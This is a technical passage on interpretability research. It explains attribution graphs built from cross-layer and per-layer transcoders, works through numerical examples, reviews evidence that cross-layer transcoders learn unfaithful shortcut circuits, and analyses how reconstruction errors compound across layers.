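With the attention patterns and normalization divisors fixed, the features' thresholds are the only nonlinear part left. Each feature's input, before its threshold applies, is a weighted sum of earlier features' activations, plus contributions from the tokens and the error terms. The computation on the prompt therefore resembles one large conventional neural network whose units are features at token positions.

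### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph of a prompt has four types of node.

| Node | What it writes to the stream | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | The embedding of one prompt token | None |
| Active feature | Its decoder vectors times its strength | From earlier nodes |
| Reconstruction error | $e_\ell$ at one layer and position | None |
| Output logit | Nothing | From all other types |

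A graph normally includes output nodes for several likely next tokens. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), by default includes enough tokens to cover 95% of the predicted probability, up to ten. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the dictionary doesn't explain where the errors come from, so a trace stops when it reaches one.

An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. For a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$, the weight is

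$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^\top J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, e_t$$

where $z_s$ is the source's strength, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is now the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ is the frozen Jacobian, which describes how a change in the stream after layer $\ell$ alters what the target reads when the attention patterns, divisors and MLP outputs stay constant. Holding the MLP outputs constant is what makes the effect direct, because an influence that passes through a feature in between appears as two separate edges. The sum covers only layers before the target's, since a write to a later layer cannot affect it.

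For PLTs, the sum has a single term, because each feature writes only to its own layer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to trace how Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, answers questions about pictures.

The Jacobian $J$ is a sum over all routes from source to target. At each layer in between, information either stays in the residual stream or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the recorded attention weight and the head's OV matrix. Each route is the product of these steps. With 12 heads per layer and ten intermediate layers, there are $13^{10}$, or about $10^{11}$, routes, even without counting those that visit other token positions. One backward pass through the frozen model, starting from the target's encoder vector, gives the weights of all the target's incoming edges, so the routes don't have to be listed.

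A full graph needs one backward pass per target node, so the computation grows with the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds graphs from PLTs for the Qwen-3 models, limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. Computing a graph takes seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold is applied, so they fully explain why the feature is active on the prompt, given the attention patterns.

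### A worked example

An example model has three layers and a three-dimensional residual stream. The current token is "violin", its embedding is (2, 0, 0), no attention head moves anything, and the divisors are all 1. A "violin" feature in layer 1 has the encoder vector (1, 0, 0), so its strength is 2. It writes to layer 1 with the decoder vector (0, 1, 0) and to layer 2 with (0, 1, 0.5). A "musical instrument" feature in layer 3 has the encoder vector (0, 0.5, 1).

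The Jacobian is the identity matrix here, because the residual stream passes everything on unchanged. The edge from the violin feature to the instrument feature is

$$A = 2\,\big[(0,1,0)\cdot(0,0.5,1) + (0,1,0.5)\cdot(0,0.5,1)\big] = 2\,(0.5 + 1) = 3$$

If there were a divisor of 2 in front of layer 3's MLP, the edge would be 1.5. Without the divisor, if the instrument feature were at the next token and a layer 3 head copied the violin token's vector there with an attention weight of 0.4, the edge would be $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$.

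PLTs have to reproduce the same two MLP outputs, (0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 1). The layer 1 transcoder again has a violin feature with strength 2. The layer 2 transcoder needs its own violin feature. Suppose its encoder vector is (0, 1, 0), so it reads what the layer 1 feature wrote, and its decoder vector is (0, 1, 0.5). Its strength is then also 2.

| Edge | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| "violin" embedding → violin feature, layer 1 | 2 | 2 |
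| Violin feature, layer 1 → violin feature, layer 2 | – | 2 |
| Violin feature, layer 1 → instrument feature | 3 | 1 |
| Violin feature, layer 2 → instrument feature | – | 2 |
| Total input to the instrument feature | 3 | 3 |

Both graphs explain the whole input of 3. The CLT graph has one path from the token to the instrument feature. The PLT graph has two, and the longer one runs through a copy of the violin feature. In a deeper model, each further layer that rewrites the feature would add another copy.

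In the CLT graph, layer 2's output depends only on the embedding, while in the PLT graph it depends on what layer 1 wrote. The handoff cut described earlier would distinguish these two explanations. If layer 2 of the original model copies layer 1's write, removing that write lowers the instrument feature's input from 3 to 0, but the CLT's features predict a fall to 2. PLTs can also be wrong. Their layer 2 feature would fit the data equally well with the encoder vector (1, 0, 0), which reads the embedding, because the embedding and layer 1's write always have the same strength on normal text.

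### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers have to find the small part that matters. An edge weight measures a single step, whereas the importance of a node depends on all the paths from it to the output. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to 1. With the results in a matrix $A$ whose rows are targets and whose columns are sources, the influence along all paths is

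$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

An entry of $A^2$ sums the products of edge weights over all two-step paths between two nodes, and an entry of $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths. The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops. A node's score is its influence on the output nodes, weighted by token probability.

In the PLT example, the instrument feature receives 1/3 of its input from the layer 1 violin feature and 2/3 from the layer 2 copy. Treating the instrument feature as the output, the influence of the layer 1 feature is

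$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 1$$

where the second term is the path through the copy. The copy's influence is 2/3. By direct edges alone, the copy would look twice as important as the feature it depends on.

Taking absolute values hides cancellation. If a feature receives 3 from one node and −2 from another, its input is only 1, but the two nodes get shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The score therefore measures how much a node takes part in a computation, whether it supports or opposes the result, and only the edge's sign shows which.

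Pruning first keeps the top-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold. On one prompt that ends in an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, and a looser threshold of 95% left 236. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that both thresholds are arbitrary.

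The method extends an earlier one for PLTs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) works backwards one step at a time and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest paths at each length before merging them into a graph. This can drop a node early if its influence is spread over many weak paths, which is a real risk in deep models, where amplification and redundant routes multiply the paths. Summing over all paths before pruning avoids this problem.

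### Reading a graph and testing it

In one case study, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph has three main routes, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, then through features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but they matter here only because the word starts with D, so the researchers merged them by hand into one group, called a supernode. They tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

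The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

A graph describes the local replacement model, so the researcher has to test it by changing features in the original model. This is harder for CLTs than for PLTs because a CLT feature writes to several layers. In the violin example, suppose the original model's layer 2 copies what layer 1 writes. A researcher suppresses the violin feature by subtracting both of its decoder contributions while the model runs. The subtraction at layer 1 already stops layer 2 from writing anything. The subtraction at layer 2 then removes the same contribution a second time, so the input to the instrument feature becomes −2 instead of 0.

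Constrained patching avoids this. The researcher calculates the changed MLP outputs in advance from the normal run, holds them at those values over a chosen range of layers, and lets only the later layers respond. In the example, both outputs and the instrument feature's input become zero. But this method removes effects between layers inside the range, and the result depends on where the range ends. For their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end layer that gave the largest effect on the output, so the reported effects are the largest that any choice of end layer gave.

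Some of the agreement in these tests is automatic. The interventions use the recorded attention patterns, and a direct edge is a product of fixed vectors and matrices, so suppressing the source nearly always changes the target as predicted. The tests are more informative further along, where the target's change should affect a third feature or the output. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first averaged 0.72. In the case studies, setting features to zero often did not change the output, so the researchers had to set them to negative multiples of their normal strengths. This suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

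Harrasse and colleagues used the method to trace how several models process different languages, including 12-layer models they trained on mixtures of five languages. In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers respond to the same content in several languages, while the early and late layers have more language-specific features. Changing a small set of language features in the final layers switched the output from one language to another.

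### Weights that apply to every prompt

The part of an edge that runs only through the residual stream has a component that doesn't depend on the prompt, apart from the divisor. It is the dot product between the target's encoder vector and the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between:

$$V_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

In the violin example, this virtual weight is 1.5, and multiplying it by the strength of 2 gives the edge of 3. In principle, a complete table of virtual weights would describe the CLT's circuits for all inputs, except for the parts that run through attention heads.

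Many large virtual weights have no function, because interference can create strong connections between features that are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from graphs of addition problems and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a considerable share linked features that were never active together.

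One remedy is to multiply each weight by how strongly the source is active when the target is:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\; V_{s \to t}$$

This ranking brings out many more interpretable connections. But it hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another off is never active together with it. It also ranks some extremely small virtual weights highly only because the features they connect often occur together.

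### How accurate the dictionaries are

The largest CLT for each of the two models gave these results, which are averages over text. The errors are also averages over layers.

| Model | Features | Normalised reconstruction error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | about 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

An L0 of 88 is very sparse for a whole model, since it means about five active features per layer at each token. Haiku's CLT has three times as many features as the 18-layer model's and nearly three times as many active ones, but its error is almost twice as large. Adding features reduced the error in both models, while L0 stayed roughly constant in the 18-layer model and fell in Haiku. Haiku's error is 21.7%, so about a fifth of what its MLPs write is missing from the dictionary and appears in a graph as error nodes.

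Ameisen and colleagues also compared CLTs with two simpler choices on the 18-layer model: PLTs and the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. They measured reconstruction error, sparsity and two interpretability scores assigned by language models. CLTs did better than PLTs on all of these, and both did much better than the neurons. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues write that PLTs or even neurons can produce useful graphs.

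Open replications reach similar quality on small models. For GPT-2 and the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs explain about 70 to 80% of the variance, and that about 80% of the influence in their graphs comes from tokens through features rather than from reconstruction errors. They also tried training directly to increase that share of influence instead of training for reconstruction, but the results were unstable and noisy. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* supports the claim that CLTs find interesting structure with little guidance, but it also suggests that sparse replacement models may break a mechanism into different parts than the original model does.

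The open dictionaries for larger models are mostly PLTs. The *circuit-tracer* library lists CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. It lists only PLTs for Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion, so graphs of these models contain the repeated features that a CLT would merge.

### Shorter paths

Path length, the number of edges between a token embedding and an output, is a simple measure of how hard a graph is to follow. The average weights each path by its influence. In the worked example, again with the instrument feature as the output, the CLT graph has an average path length of 2. The PLT graph has one path of length 2 with a third of the influence and one of length 3 with two thirds, so its average is 2.67.

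On one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 edges with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs, each with 10 million features in total. A path with two edges passes through one feature, so the average path passed through 1.3 features in the CLT graph and 2.7 in the PLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues also compared path lengths over a set of prompts from pretraining text, and they count shorter paths among the most important advantages of CLTs.

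The clearest example of a shortened path also comes from one prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". The PLT graph contains a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph replaces this path with features in layer 1, the model's first layer with an MLP.

Such amplification chains probably offset dilution. The residual stream's norm also grows in the 18-layer model, so the model has to keep amplifying early information that it needs at the end. A CLT feature can represent all of this amplification because it has a separate decoder vector for every later layer.

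Merging the chain also makes a trace less fragile. If one layer's dictionary lacks the Copenhagen feature, the PLT chain breaks there, and the graph no longer connects the output to the token through that chain. If each of seven dictionaries independently had a 95% chance of containing the feature, the whole chain would be intact only 70% of the time.

A CLT can shorten a computation only so far, because each feature only compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. For example, a single feature that reads two numbers separately can't reliably detect that they add up to 5. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since both totals contain the same four contributions. If the first two inputs exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must too, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. A correct detector therefore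 needs an earlier layer of features for particular combinations of numbers. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found such features, including one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which feeds features for sums ending in 5.

Despite this limit, a CLT graph can still omit intermediate steps. In the PLT graph of the Copenhagen prompt, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this exchange.

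## Intermediate steps that cross-layer transcoders leave out

The CLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt may be wrong about how the model reaches "Denmark". Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also has Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthen each other, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful, because it produces the same outputs by different steps. They add that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data could have learned a different function from the model's and be inaccurate on unusual text. They hoped to reduce this risk by training on varied text and making the CLT reproduce every layer's output, not just the final one.

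Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the problem is systematic. The training objective, they argue, rewards a CLT for depth collapse, which means replacing a multi-step circuit with a one-step lookup from inputs to outputs.

### A circuit whose steps are known

Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, so that they knew its steps in advance. It has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, which gives 16 possible inputs. The XOR of two inputs is true if exactly one of them is true. The first layer has four neurons:

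$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a is true and b is false, $e = 1+1-1 = 1$. For every other combination of a and b, $e$ is 0. So $e + f$ is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are equal, and $g + h$ does the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

It outputs 1 only if both pairs differ, which happens on four of the 16 inputs. Each of the nine quantities, from $a$ to $i$, has its own direction in the residual stream.

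Lange and colleagues trained PLTs and a CLT on all 16 inputs, with 32 features per layer, and both methods reproduced the two layers perfectly. The second-layer PLT found the real mechanism. Its encoder vectors read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and its features are active only when the answer is true.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT stopped using second-layer features and was left with eight working features, all in the first layer. Four of them correspond to the four inputs with a true answer, and each writes the intermediate values and the final answer $i$. The other four detect a pair whose members are equal, and cancel what the first four would otherwise write. First-layer features can write $i$ directly because each has a second decoder vector that writes to the second layer's output. A graph built from this CLT would connect the inputs to $i$ and leave out the links from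 $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to $i$. In the real network those links are the only source of $i$, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation.

Here, the training data contain every possible input and the CLT reproduces each layer's output exactly, so both safeguards that Ameisen and colleagues hoped for are in place. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that step-by-step matching should help, because two sorting algorithms that have to agree on the contents of memory after every operation are probably the same algorithm. This argument works for PLTs, which compute each layer's output from the model's own state just before that layer. A CLT also has to match every state, but it can compute all of them from the first one.

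### Why training favours the shortcut

The sparsity penalty favours features with many decoder vectors, as in the earlier example of ten equal writes. Even without the tanh, nine decoder vectors of length 1 have a joined length of $\sqrt{9}$, so their penalty is 3 rather than 9. A tenth adds only 0.16, while a new feature in a later layer adds 1. Some CLTs have no sparsity penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token (TopK), so extra decoder vectors are not penalised at all.

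The toy network shows how much a lookup can reduce the penalty. A CLT that follows the network's steps needs five features, one for each neuron. A lookup CLT could have twelve first-layer features, one for each input on which at least one pair differs. Each would sum the four inputs, using the signs of its own combination, and subtract 3, which gives 1 on that combination and 0 on the other 15. The table gives the number of active features and the penalty without the tanh.

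| Input | Number of inputs | Step by step: active features / penalty | Lookup: active features / penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1.73 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Average | 16 | 1.25 / 1.25 | 0.75 / 0.93 |

The lookup is cheaper by both measures, and both CLTs have zero reconstruction error, so training has no reason to prefer the correct one. (Lange and colleagues standardised the activations first, which is partly why their CLT settled on a different set of features.)

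Lookup tables need many features as the number of pairs grows. With $k$ pairs instead of two, the network's own steps need $2k+1$ features, whereas a lookup needs $2^k$ features just for the inputs with a true answer. For ten pairs that is 21 features versus 1,024, and for 20 pairs it is 41 versus about a million. The toy experiment made a lookup easier, since each layer had 32 features for only 16 inputs. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookups may be infeasible for more complicated computations, which would force a CLT to represent the steps.

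Many of the computations that people trace in language models have small lookup tables, though. A CLT with millions of features has room for one feature per capital city, each writing the country directly. The limit on single features, described earlier with numbers that add up to 5, doesn't prevent this. Features for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 could each write whatever the "sum is 5" feature would have written, and the sum feature would then disappear from the graph.

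If spare capacity encourages lookups, larger dictionaries should be less faithful. Ameisen and colleagues found a slight tendency of this kind in the 18-layer model. When they changed an early feature in both the original model and the local replacement model, the directions of the resulting changes agreed less well for their largest CLTs, though collapse is only one possible reason.

### Signs of collapse in language models

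Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues tested two predictions of their theory. If early features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) perform computation that the model does in later layers, the CLT should have more active features in its early layers than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) do, and its graphs should depend more on those layers.

For the first prediction, they trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active features per layer. They trained the PLTs jointly, with the loss summed over layers, to make the comparison fair. In the PLTs, the number of active features was similar in every layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many as later layers, and the last layers had very few.

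This result is consistent with collapse, but a well-behaved CLT would produce a similar pattern. When a CLT merges an amplification chain, it leaves one active feature at the chain's first layer, so active features shift towards the early layers whether or not the CLT also skips real steps.

A CLT for a larger model doesn't have to concentrate its features in the first layers, although its last layers still rely heavily on features from earlier ones. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, with exactly 360 active features per token. One version had ten in every layer, and the other could distribute them freely. The free version gave the first layers more features than their low reconstruction error seemed to warrant (13.8 in layer 3, for example), and Zhuo and colleagues cite Lange and colleagues' argument as an explanation.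 The last layer had only 0.9. But the number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, in the middle of the model, where MLP outputs are hardest to reconstruct. A CLT trained with a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed number of active features peaked in the same layer.

Other CLTs also write mostly to later layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B and measures what fraction of each feature's decoder norm goes to layers after the one it reads. The fraction is generally above 0.8 for features that don't line up with a neuron in the model. Some late-layer features do line up with a neuron, and these write more locally, with a fraction around 0.5. Writing mostly to later layers isn't by itself evidence that a feature skips a step, because a feature that persists across layers also has to write to them.

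To test the second prediction, Lange and colleagues built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B with an open CLT and with PLTs. They used memorised passages, prompts they wrote themselves and sentences from the internet (60 prompts in the text, 45 in a figure caption). For each layer, they added up the positive edges to calculate what share of the contribution to the top output came from features up to that layer. With PLTs, the share grew steadily with depth. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

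The concentration is much stronger than the number of active features would suggest. Merged amplification chains would again explain part of it, and the two sets of dictionaries came from different groups, so they differ in more than their decoders. Lange and colleagues call the evidence from real models preliminary and indirect.

The usual quality scores don't show whether a CLT has left out steps that the model takes, and one of them may even be higher when it has. The replacement score is the share of the influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes only through features, not error nodes. If 90% of every node's input comes from features, a path with two edges keeps 81% of its influence and a path with seven edges keeps 48%. A shortcut therefore raises the score even when the model takes seven steps. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61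 for the CLT and 0.37 for PLTs. The completeness score, which is calculated from each node's inputs separately, was nearly the same (0.80 and 0.78).

Matching the model's behaviour is no better as a test, because both kinds of dictionary reproduce the toy network's behaviour perfectly. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that CLTs and PLTs also perform very similarly when they replace the MLPs of an image classifier, though their internal structure is quite different.

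### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The MIT licence, a common open-source software licence, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Lange and colleagues used a PLT graph and a CLT graph to study how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell", and got a different answer from each.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine at the word "or". One promotes any form of "sell". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs, promotes present-tense verbs in general, and is connected to the earlier verbs in the list. The "sell" features receive input from features for "and/or" and for software licences, and directly from particular words of the MIT text. Lange and colleagues interpret this as ordinary grammar plus a little memorisation.

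The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that is active at exactly the commas in this list. Both connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which respond to individual tokens or are active nearly everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense features. A reader of this graph would conclude that the model has simply memorised the licence.

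They then checked whether the present-tense features were real. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected position in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Steering the features with a strength of −0.7 made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". The features were also active on a licence the researchers had made up, and steering them there changed the predictions to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

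The activation test is good evidence that the features are general and not specific to the MIT text. The steering test is weaker than it looks because the two features are in layers 22 and 25 of a 26-layer model and directly promote present-tense verbs. Subtracting them would make such verbs less likely however the model had arrived at its prediction. A critic also pointed out that the CLT may have missed one feature in this case. Lange and colleagues replied that the sparsity penalty makes such misses likely and that they were working on more cases.

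They also admit that the CLT could be right here. The model may retrieve the licence by a shallow lookup, and the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the PLTs. One reason to doubt the CLT is that they report poor CLT performance on memorised sequences, which should be the easiest case for a lookup. They can't yet explain this.

### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

Another critic argued that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an input on which the toy CLT fails. Lange and colleagues hadn't run that test, but the twelve-feature lookup above does fail on a new input. When $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the network computes $e = 2$ and $i = 1$. No lookup feature that writes to $i$ is active, so the lookup outputs 0. It matches the network on all 16 original inputs but not on this one, where $a$ takes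 a new value.

Lange and colleagues replied that good predictions on new inputs would still not be enough. One program can multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. Both can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. The critic's standard is sufficient for predicting a model's answers. Finding out whether a model works out an answer or has memorised it requires the stricter standard, because the two look alike in a collapsed CLT.

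Interventions offer a more practical criterion. When $a$ and $b$ differ and $c$ and $d$ differ, the network outputs 1. Setting $e$ and $f$ to 0 after the first layer changes the output to 0, but the lookup predicts no change because it doesn't use $e$ or $f$.

### Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful

PLTs can't skip a layer, but they can misrepresent what happens inside one. Olah demonstrates this with a single layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

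$$y_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

A transcoder trained on varied inputs finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature specifically for that input, which detects all three values at once and writes all three outputs. It also changed its ordinary features for those positions to be inactive on the repeated input. The layer processes this input like any other, so the transcoder memorised something that the model hadn't.

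The incentive is again sparsity, since one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. Olah found that the memorising features depend on the product of the input's repetition rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty. Internet text contains many repeated passages, including software licences, so this is relevant to the MIT case. If PLTs tend to invent memorisation, it is notable that the PLT graph was the one with less of it. But this is only a toy result, and Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

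Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs and PLTs more broadly in the 18-layer model by changing an early feature and checking whether the local replacement model responded as the original model did. Both kinds matched the direction of the original response about equally well. PLTs had smaller errors in the size of the response one layer after the change, but the largest PLTs' errors then grew slightly faster over several layers. Collapse could explain the CLTs' larger initial error, because a CLT that has skipped a step can't respond to a change in that step. Overall, the test doesn't show that PLTs are clearly more faithful.

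### Proposed remedies

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to change the sparsity penalty. The new penalty would add up the lengths of the decoder vectors for each layer instead of measuring the length of the joined vector, so $N$ equal vectors would count $N$ times as much as one. They had not trained a CLT this way. A researcher who tried it on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were spread across layers. The decoder lengths also varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh.

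The tanh may explain why so little changed. Suppose again that ten layers need the same write and that each write alone would put a value of 1 inside the tanh.

| Arrangement | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ten features, one decoder vector each | 7.6 |
| One feature, joined decoder vector | 1.0 |
| One feature, ten lengths added inside the tanh | 1.0 |
| One feature, a separate tanh for each layer | 7.6 |

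Adding the decoder lengths inside the tanh barely matters, because the function has already levelled off. Only a separate tanh for each layer removes the reduced penalty for writing to several layers with one feature. That version would also stop favoring the merging of amplification chains, which is the reason for using CLTs. And it would only make the penalty for a shortcut equal to the penalty for a faithful second step, so training would still not favor the faithful one.

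A second proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, for example five, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. This would rule out the longest jumps, which Lange and colleagues say are involved in many of the worst cases. It would not have helped in the toy network, where the shortcut spans only two layers. A CLT could also link several windows together.

Another option is to penalise large differences in L0 between layers. Lange and colleagues warn that this could force a CLT to learn spurious features for layers that do little. One version of Zhuo and colleagues' CLT has ten active features in every layer, which is an extreme form of this rule. It leaves 27.6% of the variance unexplained, only slightly more than the 27.1% for the version whose L0 can vary between layers. Zhuo and colleagues didn't test whether it was more faithful, and it might not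 be, since early features can still write to every later layer.

The most direct approach is to train for faithfulness itself. Lange and colleagues suggest rewarding features whose activity follows that of the model's neurons. Olah tried a different method, which penalises differences between the transcoder and the MLP in how each output responds to a small change in each input (their Jacobians):

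$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

For the absolute-value layer, each output should respond only to its own input, but the memorising feature makes three outputs respond to all three inputs. Computing full Jacobians would take far too much computation, so Olah estimates the difference from the responses to random vectors. Penalising this difference removed the memorising feature but slightly rotated the ordinary ones. However, a transcoder could imitate the right Jacobian with features that have large weights but are barely active. Also, because neurons in superposition serve several features at once, the model's own Jacobian contains clutter that a good transcoder should not copy.

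Applied layer by layer to a CLT, this penalty would catch the collapse in the toy network. The real second layer responds to $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ when the answer is true, while the collapsed CLT has no second-layer features. But it would also penalise a CLT that correctly merges two layers computing one feature in parallel, because the later layer does respond to its input. A usable version would have to penalise missing features in the later layer only when that layer reads what the earlier one wrote.

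## Reconstruction errors that grow from layer to layer

Even a dictionary that follows the model's own steps reproduces its MLP's output imperfectly. When dictionaries replace all the MLPs at once, these errors enter the residual stream and become part of the input to later layers. Layer 2's dictionary receives layer 1's error, and layer 50's dictionary receives the combined effects of the 49 errors before it. The dictionaries were not trained on inputs containing these errors, so they are likely to be less accurate on them than they were in training.

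### How an error passes from layer to layer

Let $F_l(x)$ be everything that layer $l$ adds to the stream $x$, through attention and MLP together. Let $x_l$ be the stream in the original model, $\hat x_l$ the stream in the replacement model, and $e_l = \hat x_l - x_l$ the error. The replaced layer adds $F_l(\hat x_l) + \varepsilon_l$, where the new error $\varepsilon_l$ is the difference between its output and what the original layer would have added to the same stream. Subtracting the original model's update gives

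$$e_{l+1} = e_l + F_l(\hat x_l) - F_l(x_l) + \varepsilon_l \;\approx\; (I + J_l)\,e_l + \varepsilon_l$$

The Jacobian $J_l$ describes how the original layer's output responds to a small change in its input. The identity matrix $I$ appears because the residual connection carries the old error forward, and $J_l e_l$ is the layer's response to that error. The first equality is exact for both CLTs and PLTs, but the approximation holds only while errors are small.

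Both models start from the same embedding, so $e_0 = 0$. Applying the recursion $L$ times gives

$$e_L \approx \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} (I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_{k+1})\,\varepsilon_k$$

Every later layer multiplies an earlier layer's error again, so the first layers' errors have the most opportunity to grow.

As a rough estimate, suppose that each layer adds a new error 2% as long as the stream and multiplies the length of the existing error by a gain $g$. If all the errors point the same way, their lengths add, and the total after $L$ layers is $0.02\,(g^L-1)/(g-1)$. If they point in unrelated directions, the squares of their lengths add instead, and the total is $0.02\sqrt{(g^{2L}-1)/(g^2-1)}$. For $g=1$, these become $0.02\,L$ and $0.02\sqrt{L}$.

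| Gain per layer | Same direction, 18 layers | Same direction, 100 layers | Unrelated, 18 layers | Unrelated, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 1.05 | 0.56 | 52 | 0.14 | 8.2 |

With a gain of 0.9, the error levels off, and adding layers no longer increases it. With a gain of 1.05, an error that is about half as long as the stream after 18 layers is 52 times as long as the stream after 100. No real model would reach that number, because the linear approximation fails long before. It only means that the replacement model's state is no longer related to the original's. Keeping the total error at 20% of the stream's length over 100 layers at this gain would require the new error at each layer to be below 0.01%.

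A new error of 2% is plausible. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model leaves about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained. This is a squared measure, so the error is about 34% as long as the output ($\sqrt{0.115} \approx 0.34$). If an MLP's output were 6% as long as the stream, the error would be about 2% as long as the stream.

### What sets the gain

Real gains differ by direction, so they have to be measured. A neuron that cancels 90% of a feature also cancels 90% of an error along the same direction, so the gain there is 0.1. Self-repair also reduces errors. A layer that amplifies a feature's direction by 30% increases an error in that feature by 30% too.

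The growth of the residual stream matters too, because the error's size should be judged relative to the rest of the stream. In Oskin's models, this growth would reduce the relative size of an otherwise unchanged error by about 13% per layer over the last four layers.

Dictionaries add a source of error that no smooth gain describes, because a small change in a feature's input can turn the feature off. A JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1 and an input of 1.02 has a strength of 1.02. If an earlier error lowers the input by 3%, to 0.99, the strength falls to 0 and the feature writes nothing. A CLT feature writes to every later layer, so losing it causes errors at all of them. Because these errors have a common cause, they are less likely to cancel.

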